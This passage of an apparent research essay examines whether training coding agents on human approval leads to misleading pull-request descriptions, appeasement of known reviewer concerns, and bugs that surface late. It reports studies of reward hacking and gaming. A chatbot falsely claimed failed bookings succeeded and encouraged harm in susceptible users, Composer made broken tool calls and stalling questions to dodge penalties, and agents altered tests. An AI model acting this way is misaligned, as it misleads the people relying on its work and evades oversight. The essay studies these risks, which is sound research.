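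The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. This figure is better treated as a count of conspicuous mismatches than as an estimate of how many descriptions mislead. Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by type. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that were not in the diff. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. Many of the 432 came from the flagged group, so these shares overrepresent problems the score can detect. The score would mostly miss statements that are true but misleading.

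Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Much of this difference comes from GitHub Copilot, which submitted 12% of the pull requests but 234 of the 406 flagged ones. Maintainers accepted almost none of those 234. The last row of the table shows the published figures with Copilot removed.

| | Accepted, strong mismatch | Accepted, other descriptions |
|---|---|---|
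| All five agents | 28.3% of 406 | 80.0% of 22,841 |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.4% of 234 | 59.4% of 2,441 |
| The other four agents | roughly 62% of 172 | roughly 83% of 20,400 |

Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from about 52 percentage points to about 20. OpenAI Codex accounts for 128 of the remaining 172 cases, and the other three agents have too few to show a clear difference. The association remained in a regression that controlled for agent, task type and change size, so Copilot alone doesn't explain it.

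The mismatch may not have caused the rejection, though. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that some of the flagged pull requests were unfinished attempts, which maintainers would have closed whatever the description said.

The study gives fairly good evidence that conspicuous mismatches rarely help an agent, but it can't measure successful persuasion. A description that successfully hides a fault fits the diff in every way the score measures, so it belongs to the 80% group and its approval makes that group look better. The dataset also doesn't measure correctness, so an accepted pull request with a poor description may contain good code. It is also unclear whether maintainers were responding to the descriptions. In the sample that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 79.1% of merged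 pull requests had no visible round of feedback and no edits by a reviewer.

Training on approval would probably discourage descriptions that plainly don't match the diff, since reviewers accept those pull requests much less often than average. It would not discourage descriptions that match the diff but omit a known failure. An agent's mismatch score could therefore improve during training while its false approval rate rises.

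### Description style and merge rates

Each agent has a recognizable writing style. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) measured features such as headings, lists, code blocks, emoji and polite phrases in 33,596 descriptions by the same five agents. It then compared the agents' merge rates and the median time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it.

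| Agent | Style of description | Merge rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | about 1 minute |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emoji | 59.0% | 2 hours |
| Devin | Few headings or lists | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 43.0% | 13 hours |

Codex had the most structured descriptions and the highest merge rate, but the times in the last column make it unlikely that structure was the main reason. Half of its completed pull requests were closed or merged within about a minute, which is hardly enough time to read a description and check it against the code. Codex shows users the finished changes before they open a pull request, so in many of these cases the user may have already decided to merge. Codex also made smaller changes than the other agents.

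Cursor's descriptions were the politest but drew the largest share of negative comments, yet Cursor had the second-highest merge rate. With only five agents, almost any trait can correlate with merge rates by chance. The agents also differ in their users, tasks and projects. Watanabe and colleagues make no causal claim, and they note that clear structure may just accompany simpler changes or better code. Comparing different descriptions by one agent, for similar changes in the same project, would be more informative.

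### Training and the missing experiment

Little direct evidence shows how training changes what agents write about their code. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that explanatory text became more common in a small model's wrong solutions when a judge model penalized the cheating it detected. Human reviewers might have a different effect, since they are deciding whether to merge a change rather than looking for cheating.

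Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may reward agents for reports that look complete, but they did not test this. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI could see how it trained the model, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it is not a controlled comparison. Yang and colleagues mention a related case in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output. A judge gave the model higher scores, although its predictions had not become more accurate.

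An experiment could test the effect on human reviewers directly by keeping the code the same and changing only the description:

1. Take one agent before and after training on reviewers' approval. Add a third version that has had the same amount of training with a reward for correctness alone.
2. Collect a set of diffs, some correct and some wrong, together with the logs of the work that produced them.
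3. Have each version describe every diff from the same logs.
4. Randomly assign the descriptions to experienced reviewers, so that nobody sees the same diff twice.
5. Compare how often the reviewers approve the wrong diffs and the correct ones.

The logs matter because an agent can omit a failed check only if it knows about the failure. The third version matters because any further training may change the descriptions. If approval training raises f, the false approval rate, and correctness training does not, the reward for approval is the likely cause. If f falls and t rises, the descriptions have become more useful. Training models to write explanations that people can check has the same aim.

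The researchers should also give reviewers some of the wrong diffs with a full account of the fault. The approval rate for these diffs would show how many of the other approvals were deliberate compromises rather than mistakes. The researchers could then check the descriptions against the logs and count false claims, omissions, and true but misleading statements separately to see which had increased.

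Earlier studies have used parts of this design. The assertion experiment kept the code fixed and varied the explanation, using human participants but no trained agent. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) kept faulty changes fixed and varied their descriptions, but its reviewers were AI models, and it did not compare descriptions written before and after approval training.

The expert time required may be one reason nobody appears to have published the full version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in f from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 360 verdicts on wrong diffs for each version of the agent. They would need more if each reviewer judged several diffs, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. At ten minutes per verdict, three versions would take about 180 hours of expert time for the wrong diffs alone.

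An experiment with fixed diffs also can't show whether training teaches an agent to make its code and description work together, for example by choosing a fix that is easy to describe convincingly. Researchers could look for this in a second round where each version of the agent also writes its own code.

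## Satisfying a reviewer's known concerns in advance

An agent can also shape the code itself to suit its reviewer. Suppose one maintainer of the JavaScript library asks for a null check (a test for a missing value) on almost every pull request. An agent that has learned this may add null checks wherever that maintainer will look, even where the value can never be missing.

Pre-emptive appeasement means adding what a particular reviewer usually asks for because it wins approval, not because the change needs it. Anticipating a reviewer is fine in itself. Good programmers do it routinely, and a pull request that already deals with the obvious objections saves everyone a round of comments.

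### A replacement test

One way to tell appeasement from useful anticipation is to ask whether the addition would still be worth making if a different, equally competent reviewer were reading the code. For example, a null check that prevents a crash is worth adding no matter who reviews it.

Project conventions usually pass this test, even arbitrary ones. Single quotes work no better than double quotes in JavaScript, but code that uses one kind throughout is easier to read and search, so any competent reviewer on a project with that rule would want the agent to follow it. The distinction is harder to draw when one maintainer wrote all the rules or reviews nearly everything. In that case, the imagined replacement reviewer should know the project and its users but not share that maintainer's habits.

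Applied to the string function, the test gives results like these:

| Addition | Worth making for any competent reviewer | Worth making only to please this one |
|---|---|---|
| Null check | Callers can pass a missing value | An earlier line already rules out missing values |
| Exception handling | Catches one expected error and recovers from it | Catches every error and returns an empty string |
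| Extra test | Tries a flag emoji | Tries a tenth ordinary word |
| Comment | Explains why the function counts visible characters | Repeats what the next line does |
| Refactoring | Reuses the library's own character counter | Renames variables in a neighbouring function |

Broad exception handling can do more harm than the other additions because it hides failures. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of long-running software projects, describes an agent that replaced a specific validation step with code that broadly suppressed errors. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the error, but the change broke behaviour the specification required.

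The replacement test only shows whether an addition is useful. An agent might add a pointless check out of habit, whoever the reviewer is, and that would not be appeasement. Showing appeasement also requires evidence that the addition depends on what the reviewer rewards.

### When appeasement does harm

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, half of them wrong, and 40% of the correct patches and 40% of the wrong ones fail to address one of the reviewer's known concerns. The reviewer rejects those 40 patches, which leaves 30 correct and 30 wrong. The reviewer then approves every correct patch and catches half of the wrong ones, so 15 of the 45 approved patches, or one third, are wrong.

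| Per 100 patches | 40 miss the concern | All meet it | All meet it, and the reviewer relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong and approved | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Approval rate | 45% | 75% | 85% |
| Wrong share of approved code | 33% | 33% | 41% |

If the agent learns to meet the concern every time, approval rises from 45% to 75%, but the share of approved code that is wrong stays at one third. The share doesn't change because the false approval rate f rises from 30% to 50%, and the approval rate for correct code rises in the same proportion, from 60% to 100%. A developer who tracked only f would mistake this for growing deception. Meeting the concern could even improve training, because each extra percentage point of correct patches then adds 0.5 points of approval instead of 0.3.

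The problem starts if the reviewer sees the expected null checks, feels reassured and looks less closely at everything else. If the reviewer then catches only 30% of the wrong patches, the share of approved patches that are wrong rises to 41%, and the incentive to be correct falls back to 0.3. Nobody appears to have measured whether satisfying a known concern makes reviewers less careful. It seems most likely with tests, since some reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they approve changes mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour.

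The example also assumes that patches that miss the concern are no more likely to be wrong than the others. But an agent that forgets null checks may well be careless elsewhere. Suppose 30 of the 40 patches that miss the concern are wrong. Rejecting all 40 leaves 40 correct patches and 20 wrong ones, and the reviewer catches ten of the wrong ones, so 20% of the approved code is wrong. If the agent then adds null checks everywhere and fixes nothing else, the wrong share rises to 33%. The reviewer is as careful as before, but no longer rejects those 30 wrong patches for missing null checks.

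Appeasing a reviewer does harm by reducing scrutiny or by adding unneeded code, which someone has to read and maintain even when the patch is correct. If an agent adds an unneeded check so that a reviewer won't reject a correct patch, it makes the patch somewhat worse in order to make it look good. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

### How an agent could learn a reviewer's preferences

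An agent trained on review feedback can learn only what pleases reviewers on average unless its input identifies the reviewer. If it sees the reviewer's name, it can learn to add null checks for one maintainer and leave them out for another. Past comments in the project's history can show a reviewer's preferences too, even if that reviewer wasn't in the training data. Many repositories also contain written instructions for agents. An agent that follows an instruction such as "handle all errors" is just doing what it was told, but the instruction may have started as one person's pet concern, and the agent can apply it far more broadly than its writer intended.

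Reviewers must also differ in stable ways. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, compared the review comments that core and peripheral developers made on agents' pull requests. Both groups mostly discussed how easy the code would be to maintain. Peripheral developers focused more on how the code was organized, and core developers more often suggested a different solution. These group differences are modest. Differences between individual reviewers could be larger, but the study did not measure them.

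### Training on simulated users

The closest evidence from training experiments that a model can learn to treat susceptible evaluators differently comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then talked to more simulated users.

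One of the four settings has a clear parallel in coding. In it, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the user saw only what the chatbot wrote. Users tended to give poor ratings to replies that mentioned the error. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip.

Another setting tested whether the chatbot would single out susceptible users. Users told it about a temptation, such as drug use, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it. A short background on each user hinted that these susceptible users were gullible and the others independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice. The result also held when the background did not describe the susceptible users as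 gullible, so the chatbot needed only some cue that separated the two groups.

Overall scores would hardly reveal such targeting. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Similarly, if one code reviewer handles 2% of pull requests and their false approval rate rises from 30% to 80%, the overall rate rises by only about one percentage point. To detect it, a developer would have to compare rates for individual reviewers, but many reviewers handle too few changes for a reliable estimate.

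Williams and colleagues also tried removing training conversations that another model judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced lies about success with subtler attempts to steer users away from booking. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the data.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made some of them reward harmful replies. Their results therefore show what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how common such feedback is. They found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, all far weaker than current agents. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its work, so it can't target them individually. Reviewers on open-source projects are easier to target because their names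 and past comments are public.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with code reviewers, but a later study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also trained copies of a model on documents, this time about coding style. For some copies, the documents said that the automatic grader preferred one style and users preferred the opposite. For others, the preferences were reversed. One of the three styles tested was defensive error handling, in which code catches errors and returns a fallback value instead of failing at once.

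The researchers did this with four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across the three styles and 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than earlier ones. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks. When the documents instead described a conflict between what users and OpenAI's leadership preferred, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

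This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's coding style depend on what it believes the grader rewards. But the grader was automatic, and the documents presented the users as the people who merge code. If a company rewarded merges, those people would become the grader, and the model might then favour their preferences in the same way. This is a guess, since the o3 run did not reward human approval.

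### How much defensive code is excessive

People often complain about needless checks in agents' code, and language models that judge patches often flag them too. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models why some patches that solved a task were longer than the human fix. The models listed "overly defensive" code, such as null checks or broad exception catching, as a reason in roughly 20–30% of these patches, and wordy implementation in around 60%. But their instructions were to treat the human patch as minimal and optimal and to name at least one reason for the extra length. An extra check would therefore count as excess even if the human author should have included it.

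Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, used a better method. They took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, removed one block of changes at a time, and counted the block as unneeded if the task's tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches.

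A stricter measure reversed this comparison and put the agents 4.5 percentage points behind, but it favoured developers because it used their patches to help decide which code was needed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, agents and developers were about level. Agents don't seem to write far more unneeded code than people do, at least in patches that work.

Goel and colleagues tested how the unneeded blocks behaved and found that only 11% were inert guards or duplicate checks. The other 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising or swallowing an error on some nearby input. Some of these changes may be useful protection that the tests never exercised, and some may be harmful.

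The agents' patches changed more than twice as many lines as the developers', but on SWE-bench Verified 61% of the extra edits were tests. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code to see whether these tests were useful. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. Most of these tests would therefore pass the replacement test, even if an agent wrote them partly because reviewers like tests.

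Almost none of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Agents wrote 83% of it while making the fix, which suggests a habit rather than poor cleanup. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each solved about 81% of tasks, but Gemini left 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks per task. Differences in training could explain this gap, though the study can't show which part of training was responsible.

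There are also good reasons for agents to add checks. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found that code from earlier models was often less robust than human code, and that common faults included missing null checks and error handling. A developer who trained a model to fix those faults could easily make it add too many checks, even if no reviewer was especially concerned about them. Reviewers don't always want more checks. In one example from *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), a study of the AI reviewer CodeRabbit, a developer rejected a request for comprehensive error handling in a new function. An agent trained on that developer's approval might learn to write fewer checks.

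### Agents that give in to mistaken comments

Agents often change working code after a reviewer or user wrongly complains about it. This could lead to appeasement. If an agent earns approval by making a needless edit that a reviewer requested, training can teach the next version to make that edit before anyone asks.

In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested how Gemini models respond to simulated users who say something is wrong but give no failing case. In one set of coding sessions, four models made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints. Most of these edits did not break anything, and the two models with published figures for breakage broke a working requirement after only 5% and 8% of mistaken complaints. In another test, the complaint arrived after the agent had submitted a patch, and hidden tests were used to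 determine whether the complaint was justified. Four models broke working behaviour after 9% to 21% of the mistaken complaints.

Bui also asked models to judge a finished patch before and after a complaint. The complaint contained no evidence, but it lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement in question. The models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements that the code met a requirement. This almost never happened when the agent wrote down its claims, evidence and confidence before reading the complaint, and had a rule for using that record afterwards.

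Telling agents to stand firm worked poorly. In one test, a smaller model given this instruction left the code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports. Bui tested only Google models and used simulated users, whose mistaken complaints were usually brief, so the rates may not apply to an agent answering a maintainer's detailed comment.

Mistaken comments are common enough for this to matter, especially from AI reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* examined 17,500 CodeRabbit comments that developers had rejected. About 43% of these were false alarms, and another 18% conflicted with the developer's personal preferences. An agent that accepted every comment would have made all of those changes.

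Agents also usually keep refactoring when asked. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 small Java programs that were already fairly clean. A simulated user asked for more refactoring ten times in a row without saying what to improve. The models left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, although most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn.

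On one set of programs, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 72% of the turns where it indicated that no change was needed. Jiang and colleagues found these statements by searching for phrases, so the count may include some remarks that applied to only part of the code. The user had also asked for changes every time, so the agent was following instructions even when the edits were unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences causes the behaviour, but they did not test this.

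### Other causes of unnecessary edits

Agents make needless changes even when nobody complains. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports about problems that someone had already fixed. Recent models still proposed undesirable code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. This "action bias", as they call it, could easily come from training on tasks that almost always require a patch, with no reviewer involved. Telling agents to reproduce the bug before attempting a fix helped, but it also led them to do nothing when a bug was only partly fixed.

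Models defer to faulty tests as well as to people. In the *COBALT* experiments, models given incorrect test results often concluded that they had misunderstood the problem and rewrote their programs to match the results. GPT-5 tended to undo these changes once it received correct results. This looks more like relying on bad evidence than trying to please someone, and an agent may treat a reviewer's mistaken comment the same way.

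Revising code is also hard for weaker models. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), correctness fell by between 19% and 69% as models carried out a series of follow-up requests that developers commonly make. A model that breaks its code while trying to satisfy a reasonable request lacks skill, and better models should do this less often.

Researchers could separate appeasement from these other causes by turning the replacement test into an experiment. They would give an agent the same tasks several times, changing only the named reviewer, whose past comments would show a different pet concern each time. Experts who did not know the reviewer's name would judge whether each addition was worth keeping. The researchers would compare the same three versions of the agent as in the experiment proposed for descriptions.

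If an agent added unneeded null checks mainly when the named reviewer was known to want them, and this pattern was stronger after approval training than after correctness training, appeasement would be the best explanation. If it added them for every reviewer, that would be a general habit. Approval training could still have caused the habit, because an agent that can't tell reviewers apart will learn to add whatever most of them like.

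## Whether later consequences correct the reward

After wrong code passes review, users may complain about it, programmers may rewrite it, and maintainers may revert it. If a company fed these consequences back into training, an agent would lose the reward for some of the mistakes that reviewers missed, and the fifth premise (that no later signal removes the reward) would be false.

### Five-hour training cycles at Cursor

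Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how people respond to it in their daily work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company did this in 2026:

1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
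3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its own benchmarks to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so the rewards are based on the behaviour of nearly the same model that training is adjusting. With older data, training is more likely to keep strengthening a behaviour after it has stopped helping. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs many interactions.

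Cursor trains on live users because it can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than it can simulate the programmer. But live training supplements the usual training in simulation. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning for the next model took place in simulated sessions and rewarded correct, concise code, with extra rewards for style and communication.

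Cursor tested the live training of Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. With the newly trained version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report whether the code was more often correct, or how long an edit had to remain to be counted.

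The first two results could mean that Composer made fewer mistakes or that users noticed fewer of them. An undetected bug stays in the codebase and draws no complaints. These measures can't separate the two explanations, but better code probably accounts for most of the gain, since Composer still had plenty of ordinary mistakes to fix.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Cursor's live training went wrong. In the first, Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, a command Composer uses to read files or run programs. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

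Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing because Cursor discards the example. The failures that remained in the data made genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. This presumably left broken calls relatively more likely, even though the discarded examples couldn't directly reinforce them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

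In the other failure, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lower its reward, while a question contained no code to judge. A moderate increase in questions could have been an improvement, since asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. But because of a quirk in Cursor's reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

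Both behaviours exploited how Cursor calculated the score. In both cases the user could see that Composer hadn't done the work, so neither shows a user being persuaded that wrong code was right. They do show that an agent in live training can find gaps in a reward that its designers overlooked. These gaps were fairly easy to spot because something visibly got worse, whereas an agent that became better at hiding bugs would improve Cursor's published measures.

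### Whether users are harder to fool than a benchmark

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training carries a higher risk of reward hacking, but argue that the hacking is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do are "less forgiving". They say each attempt to exploit the reward therefore acts as a bug report for the training system.

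This is a good argument about faults that users run into. A test suite with three tests won't catch a web page that doesn't load on a phone, but the person who asked for the page will complain. Users also judge the work by requirements that nobody wrote down. However, users can only object to a fault after noticing it, and Cursor found the drop in editing through its own monitoring. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that a reward based on users' reactions captures what they want.

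In April 2025, OpenAI had a well-known failure of this kind with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update about three days after release because the model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

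Real users' ratings therefore helped to make the model worse, and a trial with real users didn't reveal the problem. Public complaints did end the update within days, so a later consequence corrected the problem in this case. But users can see flattery in ordinary conversation, whereas programmers won't complain about a bug they haven't noticed and might even give the code a thumbs-up.

### Turning users' replies into rewards

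*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), makes the strongest case for learning from users. It calls them "the most faithful verifiers" because they know what they wanted and care whether they got it. The team also considered training a reward model on users' feedback, but expected a stronger agent to exploit differences between the model's scores and what users want.

The data came from senior software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. Each of their replies contains some evidence about the assistant's previous response. "No, revert it" is an explicit rejection. An engineer who rephrases the same requirement has probably rejected the result too, while one who accepts it and moves on to the next requirement has probably approved.

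A language model labelled each response as positive, neutral or negative based on the engineer's next message. It had to cite specific words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. It also recorded whether the engineer's judgement was fair, since engineers sometimes reject work that followed their instructions. This produced 535,737 labels from 125,528 sessions. Excluding the opening task descriptions, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

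The Qwen team then trained a model on these recorded sessions with a method called Span-KTO. For each passage S with a positive or negative label, the method calculates

r(S) = log π(S) − log π₀(S)

where π(S) is the probability that the model in training gives to the passage, and π₀(S) is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. Training pushes r up for positive passages and down for negative ones, relative to a running average. Neutral passages serve as ordinary examples to imitate.

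Span-KTO worked better than imitating all the passages equally. It raised the share of tasks solved from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark of software engineering tasks. It also did better on the other three benchmarks. In a related test, discarding every passage with a negative label produced a worse model than plain imitation did, so even work that users rejected contained something useful to learn from.

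These benchmarks don't depend on users' opinions, so the results are good evidence that users' reactions contain information about correctness. The Qwen team did not measure whether the trained model's mistakes became harder for users to notice. An automatic judge rated the model's communication 26.5% better on tasks it failed to solve. This could be a benefit if the model explained its failures more honestly, but a more direct test would measure whether users can recognize a failed task.

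The paper reports exploitation of tests and automatic judges, but not of users. Some agents looked up the original fix online or changed the tests. When a judge rated web pages from their source code and screenshots, models learned to write increasingly long code to raise their scores. A judge that operated the pages in a browser did not have this problem.

The absence of exploitation with user feedback is only mildly reassuring, because the model was trained on recordings. It could copy persuasive behaviour already in them, but it couldn't try new forms on users and be rewarded for the ones that worked. The Qwen team suggests moving from recorded feedback towards online learning, which would remove this protection.

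Training can also reinforce bugs that the engineer doesn't notice. If the engineer misses a bug and asks for the next feature, the faulty response gets a neutral or positive label, and training on either label makes similar responses more likely. The labelling model would struggle to catch the bug itself, because the team removed long tool outputs from the sessions before labelling them. If the engineer discovers the bug five messages later, the complaint may count against the most recent response instead of the one that introduced the bug.

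### Faults that take longer to appear

According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is enough time for a user to notice a crash, a failed build or a button that does nothing. Some other faults nearly always take longer:

- A security hole may do no visible harm until someone attacks it.
- A concurrency bug appears only when two operations overlap in an unlucky way, which may never happen on the developer's own computer.
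- A maintenance problem, such as a duplicated function, costs nothing until someone has to change the code.

A short feedback window could shift an agent's mistakes towards bugs that take longer to surface. Suppose reviewers approve 60% of changes with either of two bugs, and the company withdraws the reward if the bug surfaces within a day. One bug disrupts ordinary use and surfaces within a day in 90% of cases. The other is a concurrency bug that does so in only 5%. The agent then keeps the reward for 6% of changes with the first bug and 57% of changes with the second. If it keeps the reward for 50% of its changes on average, training discourages the first bug and reinforces the second.

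The evidence that agents' code contains more security problems than people's is mixed. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, ran a security scanner on code from 182 projects before and after each change. Per line of source code, agents' changes introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as human changes, and 1.51 times as many severe warnings. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched an earlier set of pull requests for risky patterns and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Both methods flag suspicious code rather than confirmed vulnerabilities.

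Later security fixes could show whether developers find these problems. Xia and Miller estimate that such fixes changed agents' lines at 1.20 times the rate for human lines, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.75. That interval is too wide to tell whether developers repaired the extra problems in proportion to their number or many remain undiscovered.

A company could wait longer before calculating the reward, but the model may be replaced in the meantime. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 144 new versions in 30 days, so a penalty that arrived after a month would be based on the behaviour of a model that had already been replaced. Cursor's short cycle is meant to avoid this. The company could still save the old cases and train on them later, with less precise results.

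Late penalties also give little information about which step caused the fault. Cursor had a similar problem when it trained Composer 2.5, because one mistaken tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. To address this, it inserted hints at the step that went wrong. The company can learn from a revert three weeks after a merge that something was wrong with the change, but someone would still have to find the step that caused it. Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about longer tasks, where they expect feedback to be rarer but clearer because the user will be judging a complete result.

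### Fixes and reverts after merging

Several studies from 2026 followed merged code for weeks or months and compared agents' changes with human ones. They include studies by Xia and Miller, by Kraishan, and by Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (*Who Finishes the Job?*). Another, *Will It Survive?* by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, tracked about 649,000 lines in 215 projects.

| What happened after the merge | Agents | Humans |
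|---|---|---|
| Verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 3.7% of changes | 2.3% |
| Bug fix altered the line within 180 days (Xia and Miller) | 4.0% of lines | 2.7% |
| Revert within 90 days, OpenAI Codex (Kraishan) | 6.1% of changes | 11.5% |
| Revert within 90 days, Devin (Kraishan) | 14.5% of changes | 11.5% |
| Any modification by the end of 2025 (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab) | 28.0% of lines | 34.5% |

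Agents' code seems to need somewhat more repair, although it doesn't change more often overall. The differences between agents are larger than the table's other rows suggest. In Kraishan's data, maintainers reverted Devin's changes more often than human ones and Codex's about half as often as human ones. The other three agents' revert rates were close to the human rate. People choose which agent gets which task, so these differences don't necessarily reflect the agents' quality.

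For training, the low absolute rates matter more than the comparison with humans. METR's maintainers and the study of merged performance fixes found many flaws, but only about 4% of merged changes received a verified fix, which suggests that most flaws are not corrected promptly. Many of the flaws METR's maintainers objected to were matters of style, though, and may never need a fix. *Merged, Not Measured* also found that nearly half of the merged performance fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Some of those changes may be bugs that nobody has run into yet.

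About half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted within 30 days came in the first week, so a one-week window would catch many of the faults that surface in a month. Tracing a fix to the change that made it necessary is harder. The researchers first looked for later bug fixes that edited at least one of the same files, and found one for 22.9% of the agents' merged changes. After people and a language model checked whether each fix really repaired the agent's change, the figure fell to 4.5%. A company that automatically penalized an agent whenever a later fix touched the same file would be wrong about four times out of five.

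Reverts are clearer, but they miss a lot. Kraishan identified them from commit messages, so the count leaves out bad code that a maintainer quietly rewrote. The search covered only the file that each pull request changed most, and a revert in that file may have undone someone else's work.

An agent rewarded for merges could even benefit from its own mistakes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent that made the original change. If every merge earns a reward and nothing takes it back, that agent earns one reward for the faulty change and another for repairing it. This probably isn't a strong incentive to write faulty changes, because agents have little control over whether someone asks them for a repair.

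### Why unchanged code may still be wrong

A company can automatically measure whether code survives unchanged, without having to decide what a later change was for, so survival seems like an attractive reward. But Rahman, Begoug and Shihab note that code may survive because it works, because nobody has found its faults, or because it sits in a part of the project that people rarely touch.

They found that a file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether someone would modify it than the words in its code. The scores were 0.78 and 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Survival therefore partly measures where the code is. An agent rewarded for survival could learn to put new code in rarely edited files and avoid frequently edited ones, even when the right fix belongs there. It could also learn to write code so tangled that nobody wants to change it.

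Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that bug fixes made up 35.6% of later changes to agents' code and 32.5% of later changes to human code. If hidden faults explained most of the survival of agents' code, its share of bug fixes should be clearly larger than that of human code, so this small difference does not suggest that they do. However, the researchers inferred the purpose of each change from keywords, and both figures omit faults that had not surfaced by the end of 2025.

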